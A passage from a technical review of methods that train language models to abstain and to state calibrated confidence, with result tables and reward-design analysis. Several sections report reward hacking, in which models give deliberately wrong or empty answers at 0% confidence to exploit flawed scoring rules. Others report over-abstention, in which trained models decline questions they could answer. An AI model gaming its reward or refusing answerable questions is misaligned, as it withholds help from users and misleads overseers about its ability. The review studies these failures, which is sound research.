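where $p_j$ is the share of samples that give answer $j$. Entropy is 0 if all ten samples agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure", however accurate the model is. The saving is smaller than it sounds, because every training example still includes the correct answer.

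R-Tuning-U had a higher AP than R-Tuning in all six ParaRel comparisons but in only two of six on MMLU. It also beat an ordinarily fine-tuned model that took ten samples at test time and used their agreement as its confidence. Zhang and colleagues found this surprising, but agreement was a weak baseline. Answer probability, which needs no sampling, ranked the ordinary model's answers better than agreement did in 8 of 12 cases.

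### An "I don't know" dataset

*R-Tuning* labeled each question based on a single answer. But Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled ten answers from Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat to each of about 88,000 TriviaQA questions. They counted a question as known if the share of correct answers reached a threshold, usually 100%. For known questions, the training target was one of the model's own correct answers, so training didn't introduce new facts. For unknown questions, the target was a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge.

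With the threshold at 100%, 45% of the test questions were labeled "known" and 55% "unknown". The main score, the truthful rate, is the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or declines to answer when they are labeled "unknown". All figures below are percentages of the test questions.

| Method | Right answers, TriviaQA | Correct abstentions, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, Natural Questions |
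|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 | 69.9 |
| Preference training | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 | 66.5 |
| Best of ten answers | 38.4 | 40.6 | 79.0 | 68.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model very cautious. It answered 35% of the TriviaQA questions, and 17% of those answers were wrong. But it also declined more than two-fifths of the questions labeled "known", or 19% of all questions.

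Preference training recovered many of these answers. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on half of the dataset, then sampled its responses to the other half and built pairs for direct preference optimization. The pairs ranked a right answer above an abstention for known questions, and an abstention above a wrong answer for unknown ones. Unlike the supervised fine-tuning data, they included examples of mistaken abstentions. The last method in the table trained a separate model on such pairs and used it to pick the best of ten responses. On Natural Questions, where the model knew less, preference training led it to answer more questions but lowered the truthful rate below that of supervised fine-tuning.

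As the researchers raised the threshold, the model declined more questions and its truthful rate rose. They concluded that a high threshold makes a model more truthful, but this result follows partly from the scoring, because they used the same threshold to label the training questions and to judge which abstentions were correct. At a threshold of 100%, declining a question that the model gets right nine times in ten counts as truthful, and a model that declined everything would score 55%.

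Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama on labels made for two other models, Mistral-7B and Baichuan2-7B. Correct answers dropped to 18.4% and 8.9% respectively, and the truthful rate to 69.0% and 61.9%. They took this as evidence that the labels must come from the model being trained. That is likely, but both sets also contained more "unknown" labels, which would have made Llama more cautious whichever model they were made for.

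### Prudence and over-conservativeness

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, scored abstention by comparing a model's responses before and after training. Let $N_{a \to b}$ be the number of questions with outcome $a$ before training and $b$ after it. Then

$$\text{prudence} = \frac{N_{\text{wrong}\to\text{declined}}}{N_{\text{wrong}\to\text{declined}} + N_{\text{wrong}\to\text{wrong}}}, \qquad \text{over-conservativeness} = \frac{N_{\text{right}\to\text{declined}}}{N_{\text{right before}}}$$

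where "wrong" before the arrow includes any question that the original model declined. Prudence leaves out questions that the model learned to answer correctly. The honesty score combines the two:

$$\text{honesty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\text{prudence} + 1 - \text{over-conservativeness}\bigr)$$

A model that never declines scores 50%, and so does one that always declines.

The researchers trained Llama-2-chat models on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, with ten sampled answers each. They counted a question as known if at least one of the ten answers was right, a threshold of 10%. They called the basic recipe Absolute. Two other versions added a statement of confidence before the answer to each known question. The numerical version gave the success rate as a percentage, and the verbal version used five phrases, from "I'm really not sure about this" to "I'm absolutely certain". Multisample kept all ten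 samples as separate examples and replaced each wrong answer with an abstention. The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, in percent.

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Prompt only | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Absolute | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence as a number | 61.1 | 12.4 | 74.4 | 69.8 |
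| Confidence in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

Adding a confidence statement increased prudence by 11 to 13 points and over-conservativeness by at most 2.5. Yang and colleagues credit the more detailed training signal. They didn't check whether the stated percentages were calibrated. Their accuracy figure counts any response that contains the right answer, even if it includes an expression of ignorance, so it can count some abstentions as correct answers.

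The honesty score gives equal weight to over-conservativeness, measured on the 74% of questions the untrained model got right, and prudence, measured on the other 26%. One point of over-conservativeness therefore affects almost three times as many questions as one point of prudence. Going from verbal confidence to Multisample improves the honesty score by 1.8 points, but it loses right answers to another 3.8% of all questions and prevents wrong answers to only about 2.3%. A user who valued a right answer as much as an avoided error would prefer verbal confidence, despite its lower score.

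One comparison in the paper supports the argument that ordinary fine-tuning teaches guessing. The researchers tested the model on 1,000 easy questions that it had answered correctly before fine-tuning. It got 87.7% of them right after ordinary fine-tuning and about 96% after the abstention methods. Both kinds of training used the same 8,000 questions, so the gap probably arose because ordinary fine-tuning trained the model to state facts it didn't know.

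Abstention didn't carry over well to a new format. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the Multisample model had a prudence of only 9.5%. Adding 284 MMLU questions to the training set raised prudence to 79%, but over-conservativeness rose to 45% and accuracy dropped from 49.9% to 33.7%.

### Six right answers out of ten

Suppose a model gets a question right in six of ten samples. Different rules turn the same behaviour into different training examples.

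| Rule | Label | Training example |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, one test answer | known with a chance of about 60% | correct answer, then "I am sure" or "I am unsure" |
| R-Tuning-U, entropy of ten samples | depends on the wrong answers and the other questions | correct answer, then "I am sure" or "I am unsure" |
| Cheng and colleagues, threshold 100% | unknown | abstention |
| Cheng and colleagues, threshold 50% | known | one of the model's right answers |
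| Yang and colleagues, threshold 10% | known | a right answer, in one version after "about 60%" |
| Yang and colleagues, Multisample | both | six right answers and four abstentions |

The entropy rule can classify two questions differently even if they have the same success rate. If the four wrong answers are identical, the entropy is 0.67, and if all four differ, it is 1.23. With a cut-off between these values, the first question would count as known and the second as unknown.

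Under Multisample, the model should learn to give a right answer 60% of the time and decline 40% of the time. Greedy decoding can still make it decline, because the abstentions all begin with the same words, while the right answers may begin in several ways. If the 60% is split equally between two openings, each has a probability of 30%, so the model picks the abstention's first word and declines. This may be one reason why Multisample was the most over-conservative of the trained models.

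Strict and lenient thresholds are also sensitive to chance. If a model's true success rate on a question is 90%, it has only a 35% chance of answering correctly in all ten attempts. If its true rate is 10%, it has a 65% chance of at least one right answer in ten, which is enough for the question to count as known under a 10% threshold.

The right label for a question depends on the user. A 60% chance of being right is enough to justify answering if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but not if it does twice as much harm. A single threshold builds one such judgement into the training data. To avoid this, Cheng and colleagues combined datasets made with different thresholds and began each question with an instruction that stated the level of caution. A user could then change the instruction instead of retraining the model.

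### Why trained models decline too much

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, proposed two causes of over-abstention. One, which they call static conflict, is that similar questions, such as those about the capitals of Australia and Palau, get opposite labels. The researchers represented each question by the model's internal state, a list of numbers, and measured how often an unknown question had a near neighbour among the known ones:

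$$\text{conflict rate} = \frac{\text{unknown questions whose closest known question has similarity above } \tau}{\text{all unknown questions}}$$

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two internal states, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Even with $\tau$ at 0.97, the researchers found considerable conflict across models and datasets.

Chance can also give similar questions different labels. If a model answers each of two similar questions correctly 60% of the time and one test answer decides each label, the labels will disagree 48% of the time. If a model can't tell a group of questions apart and most of them are labeled "unknown", it may decline the whole group under greedy decoding, including the questions it could have answered. The ratio of abstentions to answers in the training data matters for the same reason, and Zhu and colleagues used four abstentions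 for every answer.

The other cause, dynamic conflict, is that the model changes during training while the labels stay fixed. A model might become able to answer a question during fine-tuning, but its label for that question would still be to decline. The researchers looked for this by fine-tuning a copy of the model only on questions it already answered correctly and consistently, then retesting it on all the others. On MMLU, scores rose on 69% of the questions that had started below 0.5.

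That figure overstates the problem. The MMLU score was the probability of the right letter, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 counts as an improvement even though the model still doesn't know the answer. On TriviaQA, where the score was the success rate in ten samples, only 12% to 23% of such questions improved, depending on the number of training examples.

Their method, CRaFT, removes the conflicting examples. It drops unknown questions that improved in the trial run. From the rest, it keeps the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown ones with the least consistent. This removes many borderline cases but also tends to discard questions to which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. A model that always says "Sydney" would therefore get little training to decline that question.

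The table compares CRaFT with labels based on correctness alone, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All figures except the last column are percentages of all questions.

| Test set | Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Truthful helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | No training | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| MMLU | Correctness only | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 20.4 |
| MMLU | CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 34.0 |
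| TriviaQA | No training | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 | 0 |
| TriviaQA | Correctness only | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 | 18.8 |
| TriviaQA | CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 | 21.5 |

Zhu and colleagues say that CRaFT alleviates over-abstention, but in seven of their eight comparisons across two models and four test sets, the model trained with it declined more questions and gave fewer right answers. CRaFT did avoid more errors for each right answer lost.

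How good that exchange looks depends on the score. The researchers define theirs geometrically, but it simplifies to

$$\text{score} = R - W \cdot \frac{R_0}{W_0}$$

where $R$ and $W$ are the shares of right and wrong answers after training, and $R_0$ and $W_0$ are the shares before it. Llama-3 started with about twice as many right answers as wrong ones, so each wrong answer cancels two right ones. If they counted equally, CRaFT's lead would shrink from 13.6 points to 1.4 on MMLU and from 2.7 to 0.4 on TriviaQA.

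### Weighting examples by degree of knowledge

A more recent method avoids dividing all questions into two groups. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a knowledge score $K$, the share of right answers among five samples, each drawn after a different set of worked examples. Every training example contains the correct answer, and its weight in the training penalty is

$$w = \frac{5K + 1}{6}$$

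A question has a weight of 1 if the model always gets it right and 1/6 if it never does, so training puts less pressure on the model to state unfamiliar facts. A special "I don't know" token follows the answer only if all five sampled answers were wrong. A question with a 60% success rate typically gets three right answers in five, which gives it a weight of 0.67 and no token. Its chance of getting five wrong answers is only 1%.

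The researchers trained Llama 3.2-3B with this method and with a version of R-Tuning adapted to use the same token. Both methods kept accuracy within about two percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows how often the token followed right and wrong answers. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's accuracy, the share of right answers followed by the token, and the share of tokens that followed a wrong answer. MedQA contains medical questions, and SciQ contains science questions.

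| Test set | Method | Right answers with the token | Wrong answers with the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | R-Tuning | 50% | 90% |
| HaluEval | Knowledge weighting | 11% | 56% |
| MedQA | R-Tuning | 75% | 90% |
| MedQA | Knowledge weighting | 22% | 51% |
| SciQ | R-Tuning | 44% | 74% |
| SciQ | Knowledge weighting | 4% | 22% |

Knowledge weighting greatly reduced unnecessary doubt, but it also missed many more errors. Part of this difference comes from its stricter rule, which requires five wrong answers instead of one. AUROC, computed by treating the token as a two-level confidence score, allows for the difference in caution. By this measure, knowledge weighting did better than R-Tuning on HaluEval (0.73 against 0.70) and MedQA (0.65 against 0.57), but worse on SciQ (0.59 against 0.65).

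The paper's main score, nAUPC, favours models that rarely express doubt. Let $C$ be the share of all responses that are right and carry no token, $A$ the share that are right but carry one, and $B$ the share that are wrong and carry one. The score is the average of

$$(C + \alpha B)(C - \alpha A)$$

as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, multiplied by 100. If a model never uses the token, $A$ and $B$ are zero and the score is just its accuracy squared. On SciQ, ordinary fine-tuning had an accuracy of 62.7%, which would give it 39.3, more than the 38.1 for knowledge weighting and the 9.9 for R-Tuning. On MedQA the corresponding scores would be 4.2, 4.3 and −2.0, so the best method there was barely ahead of a model that never admits ignorance. Only on HaluEval did knowledge weighting have a clearer lead over ordinary fine-tuning, with 11.3 against 9.6.

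## Reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence

The fine-tuning methods described so far rely on labels that an experimenter fixes before training, and some of those labels become outdated as the model changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because a program can check each new answer during training and score the confidence the model stated with it.

### What correctness-only training does to confidence

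Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness encourages guessing and ignores stated confidence, so it doesn't teach models to state their confidence accurately. This doesn't explain why confidence rises with training. One plausible reason is that rewarding a correct answer makes the whole response more likely, including its wording. If correct answers tend to come in confident-sounding responses, training also encourages confident wording, including on questions the model gets wrong.

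Damani and colleagues measured the change in calibration in Qwen2.5-7B, using a version of HotpotQA for training. The model rewarded only for correctness had not learned to state a confidence, so they appended an unfinished sentence to its response and let it fill in the number. On HotpotQA, its ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed and the average ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence on HotpotQA rose from about 93% before training to almost 100% after it. The trained model's AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence no longer helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

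One test question asked who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The model rewarded only for correctness answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence, but the right answer is Annick Bricaud. A model that Damani and colleagues trained with a different reward also gave a wrong name, but stated 25% confidence.

### Adding the squared error to the reward

They call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $y$ again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

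$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

A right answer scores 1 at 100% confidence, 0.75 at 50% and 0 at 0%. A wrong answer scores −1, −0.25 and 0 at the same confidence levels.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model never gains under this reward by giving up accuracy to make its confidence easier to get right. Adding the two goals together could have created that incentive, because judging how likely a difficult answer is to be right is harder than giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence.

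Let $p$ be the true probability that an answer is right. The correctness term is worth $p$ on average. The expected squared error, from the proof given earlier for the Brier score, is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. Subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Once the model has chosen an answer, $p$ is fixed and only the last term depends on the confidence. That term is zero at $q = p$, so the best report is the true probability, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model should choose the answer most likely to be right. If "Canberra" has a 60% chance of being right and "Sydney" has 40%, the expected reward with honest confidence is 0.36 for "Canberra" and 0.16 for "Sydney". For an invented city with a 0% chance, it is 0.

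The proof shows where the expected reward is highest, but training may not reach that point. The square also changes how much each improvement adds to the reward. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected reward under correctness-only training but only 0.03 under RLCR. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.10 under correctness-only training and 0.17 under RLCR. RLCR therefore gives a smaller reward than correctness-only training for improving on questions the model usually gets wrong.

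### Why the logarithmic score fails

The logarithmic score is also proper, so it might seem an equally good addition. With equal weight, the expected reward for an honest report becomes

$$p + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

| Chance of being right | Expected reward with Brier score | Expected reward with logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
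| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0 under both the Brier and logarithmic scores. Under the logarithmic score, an honest attempt earns less than 0 on average if its chance of being right is below about 65%, because the expected reward for correctness is then smaller than the penalty for uncertainty. That penalty can reach 0.69, compared with at most 0.25 under the Brier score.

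Damani and colleagues built a toy task to test whether a model would learn to exploit this loophole. The model had to predict the next draw from five options with unknown probabilities, after seeing between zero and five earlier draws. The prompt also allowed it to output −1, an invalid option, with 0% confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 such problems. When the reward used the Brier score, the model predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. When the reward used the logarithmic score, it learned to output −1 almost every time. Its accuracy was zero, but its ECE and Brier score were also zero, the best possible values.

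The task made the loophole easy to find, since the prompt described it and most predictions were very uncertain. When Damani and colleagues used the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, the model didn't collapse. It got 59.5% of questions right with an ECE of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier version.

### Results on HotpotQA and on other questions

For the main experiment, they trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of source text. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included only one, and a third included neither. The HotpotQA test questions always included both. They also tried pairing the model rewarded only for correctness with a separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether each answer was right.

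| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | Six other datasets: ECE | Six other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

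The 0.9-point difference in HotpotQA accuracy is well within the margin of error of about 3 points, so the added term did not measurably reduce accuracy there. The classifier did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, but its scores ranked answers less well on unfamiliar questions, and it requires running a second large model.

Results on the six other datasets vary widely around their average. The last column below shows the ECE a model would have if it matched RLCR's accuracy but always stated 50% confidence.

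| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR | ECE, always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
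| Average | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

RLCR's average ECE was less than half that of correctness-only training, but barely better than that of always stating 50%. Most of the improvement therefore came from no longer stating 100% for every answer. RLCR's stated confidence was still often far off. On SimpleQA, its mean confidence could have been as high as 46%, although only 12% of its answers were right. On CommonsenseQA, its confidence was too low, and the correctness-only model had a better ECE because the dataset was easy enough to suit a model that was always nearly certain.

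The AUROC is stronger evidence that some of what the model learned carried over to subjects it hadn't trained on. Giving every answer the same confidence would score 0.50, and RLCR averaged 0.68, with 0.73 on TriviaQA and 0.55 on GPQA. On these subjects, the model had learned to rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct more reliably than it had learned how high its confidence should be.

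Two other small models gave similar results for calibration but weaker ones for ranking. Compared with correctness-only training, RLCR cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. Both models had an AUROC of only 0.58 on HotpotQA, though they reached 0.65 and 0.71 on the other datasets.

### Mathematics and the cost of a warm-up

In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. RLCR again matched the accuracy of correctness-only training, but the model's written analyses were generic and rarely referred to particular steps of a solution. They therefore tried a short supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write an analysis of each of 500 solutions from the untrained model, then fine-tuned Qwen on the results. The table shows averages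 over three mathematics datasets and five others.

| Training | Maths: accuracy | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

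Without the warm-up, RLCR ranked answers to mathematics problems clearly less well than the separate classifier did. The warm-up closed that gap but lowered accuracy on other subjects by about 7 points. Most of this loss came from a formatting habit, although Damani and colleagues first suspected that fine-tuning had made the model forget what it knew. When they read its responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer, probably because it had been trained only on problems with numerical answers. Adding a line to the prompt that told the model not to give arbitrary numbers as answers to questions unrelated to mathematics raised accuracy from 43.8% to 49.8%, though the ECE also rose, from 0.18 to 0.21.

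### The reward or the written doubt

Unlike correctness-only training, RLCR includes confidence in the reward and has the model write about its doubts before giving a number. To separate the effects of these two differences, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip this written analysis and the correctness-only model to include one.

| Training | Analysis written | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: tokens | HotpotQA: ECE | Other datasets: ECE |
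|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | yes | 62.1% | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | no | 61.7% | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness only | yes | 62.3% | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | no | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The reward improves calibration far more than the written analysis does. RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 without any analysis, while writing one improved the correctness-only model only from 0.37 to 0.34. The analysis improves RLCR further but more than doubles the number of tokens. However, this comparison removes the analysis only at test time, and the model may have learned from writing it during training. In the toy task, the researchers didn't ask for an analysis and the ECE was still 0.02, which suggests that a model can be well calibrated without one in simple cases.

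Damani and colleagues also tested whether the analyses contain useful information. They trained classifiers of three sizes to predict whether answers were correct, using either the correctness-only model's responses or RLCR's responses with the confidence removed. The analyses helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but classifiers with 7 billion did about equally well with either kind of response. The larger classifiers could apparently find the same signs of error in the solution itself, so the analyses may mainly make those signs easier to use.

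The stated confidence also helps choose among several sampled responses to a question. Weighting each response's vote by its confidence gave higher average accuracy than counting votes equally.

### Rewarding confidence alone

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a scoring rule as a reward in *SaySelf*, before RLCR. They first sampled several chains of reasoning for each question, summarized the inconsistencies between them, and used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to write such summaries as explanations of its uncertainty. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the model's stated confidence, with a reward that Damani and colleagues describe as the Brier score. The abstract of *SaySelf* reports that calibration error fell while task performance was maintained.

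Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the logarithmic score as the reward. They compare this to betting, because high confidence earns more if the answer is right and loses more if it is wrong. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered TriviaQA questions and stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10 after each answer. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, they kept the confidence used in the reward slightly above 0 and below 1, which also limits the largest penalty. Before training, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.59. They report that training improved calibration substantially, including on multiple-choice questions about medicine and common sense that the model had not trained on.

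Damani and colleagues argue that rewarding only the stated confidence can reduce accuracy. If a model honestly reports its probability *p* of being right, its expected reward under the Brier score is −*p*(1 − *p*). This reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and an answer certain to be wrong is much easier to produce. To test this, they took their correctness-only model, which had 63% accuracy, and continued training it with the Brier score as the only reward. It began giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

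This result doesn't apply to *Rewarding Doubt*, which generates the answer first, treats it as fixed, and trains only the tokens that state the confidence. The reward therefore can't teach the model to choose worse answers, or better ones. Damani and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which the Brier reward affected only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%. The ECE was 0.08, not far from RLCR's 0.03, but the AUROC was only 0.53, compared with RLCR's 0.69.

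So the remaining argument for RLCR is that it taught the model to rank its answers better. Damani and colleagues suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may reinforce each other. They also suggest that a model already trained for correctness alone may be a poor starting point. Their version used a different scoring rule, model and dataset from *Rewarding Doubt*, so it isn't a direct test of that method.

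### Which rewards invite deliberate mistakes

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out more generally when a reward encourages deliberate mistakes. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer at confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. They require that $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence increases, that reporting confidence honestly maximizes the expected reward, and that the expected reward for an honest report never falls as $p$, the probability of being right, rises.

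The last requirement reduces to a simple check. Because an honest report is already the best one, a tiny change in $q$ makes no difference to the expected reward, and only the direct effect of $p$ remains:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\bigl[p f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p)\bigr] = f(p) - g(p)$$

The gap between $f$ and $g$ can only widen as confidence rises, so it is enough to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to 0%. RLCR just meets this condition, since both earn 0. Doubling the weight on the squared error makes the reward fail, because a right answer at 0% then earns −1 and a wrong one 0. The logarithmic score fails at any fixed weight because its penalty for a right answer near 0% has no limit.

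Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each kind of reward. The table shows accuracy in percent. The second column gives a threshold for the model's chance of being right, below which a deliberate mistake earns more reward than an honest attempt.

| Reward | Mistakes pay below | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
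| Correctness only | never | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| RLCR | never | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Correctness and double Brier | 50% | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 65% | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Correctness and 0.19 × logarithmic | about 1% | 31.4 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 20.9 | 65.4 |
| Brier alone | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

HotpotQA-Modified, like the training set that Damani and colleagues used, is missing some of the necessary paragraphs. On this dataset, the double Brier reward cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both faulty combinations led to total collapse. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Under the logarithmic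 version, this response has a higher expected reward than even an answer with a 60% chance of being right, whereas rewards designed to encourage abstention use a deliberately chosen cut-off.

These results show that the loophole matters outside toy tasks, something Damani and colleagues had not found. They had expected larger models to be more at risk, but a 3-billion-parameter model collapsed and their 7-billion-parameter model did not. The two groups used different training algorithms and versions of Qwen, so size is not the only possible cause. Problem difficulty doesn't fully predict the damage. On BigMath's hard problems, the model was right less than a third of the time, but the faulty rewards did little harm.

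Rewards that pass the check can still differ in how much they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. The Brier score penalizes both equally. Tan and colleagues designed other rewards that penalize one more than the other, and the models' errors mostly shifted in the expected direction. One reward that favors caution gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. It never makes a deliberate mistake worthwhile, but training with it led to only 29.2% accuracy on DeepMath's hard problems. At a 40% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.09 with this reward, compared with 0.16 for RLCR and 0.40 when only correctness is rewarded. The low accuracy may be due to this weaker incentive to answer well.

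### Several answers, each with a probability

If a model answers "Sydney" with 40% confidence, a reader doesn't learn which other answers account for the remaining 60%. Asking again can produce other answers, but the confidences don't always add up to 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled many responses to each question, averaged the confidence in each different answer, and added up the averages. The RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on less familiar datasets.

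Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to list $K$ different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. In one example from a medical dataset, it lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward counts the right answers and subtracts the average squared error:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

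With one answer, this reward is the same as RLCR's. With three, each correct answer still adds 1, but each squared error counts a third as much. The model therefore has even less incentive to make deliberate mistakes, but also a relatively weaker incentive to state its confidence accurately.

A version of Qwen3-8B trained to give three answers was compared with three separate samples from a single-answer model trained with ordinary RLCR. On DDXPlus, a set of patient descriptions with several plausible diagnoses each, the three-answer model found more of the accepted diagnoses and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But its first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, its first answer was right 48% of the time, compared with 27% for the single-answer model.

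Calibration of the first answer was excellent on DDXPlus (ECE 0.01) and poor on MBPP (0.37), though the single-answer model was worse on MBPP (0.53). On HotpotQA-Modified, calibration was worse than the single-answer model's (0.31 compared with 0.13). Puri and colleagues found that the model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%. The right answer was among the three on fewer than 30% of the HotpotQA-Modified questions, so the total should usually have been much lower. The training rules allowed lower totals and gave them a higher reward, but the model produced them too rarely during training for the reward to reinforce them.

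## Why trained confidence bunches at a few high values

Puri and colleagues' model rarely wrote low totals, so training seldom rewarded them. The same problem arises when a model states a single confidence value. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models (Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemma4-E2B and the Allen Institute's OLMo3-7B) on DeepScaleR, a large collection of mathematics problems. All three mostly stated a few high values, whether their answers were right or wrong. Fewer than 5% of their stated confidences were below 50%.

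Reinforcement learning moved these values without spreading them out much. After training with RLCR, which subtracts the squared error of the confidence from the reward for a right answer, Qwen3-8B's three most common values still made up 68% of its statements on eight mathematics tests. Its mean confidence also changed too little with difficulty. Between MATH-500 and the harder MinervaMath, accuracy fell by 39.1 percentage points, from 90.8% to 51.8%, but mean confidence fell by only 9.7 points. Wang and colleagues write both falls with a percent sign, but the second must also be in points, because a relative fall of 9.7% would contradict the ECE they report for MATH-500. Mean confidence therefore fell from about 84% to 75%.

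They also report that discrimination did not improve during training with RLCR and two similar methods. ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. These training figures overstate the failure, because on the eight mathematics tests RLCR's AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model. AUROC may have been lower during training because the procedure discards questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and the remaining questions are harder to tell apart by difficulty.

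### Rarely written values get little training

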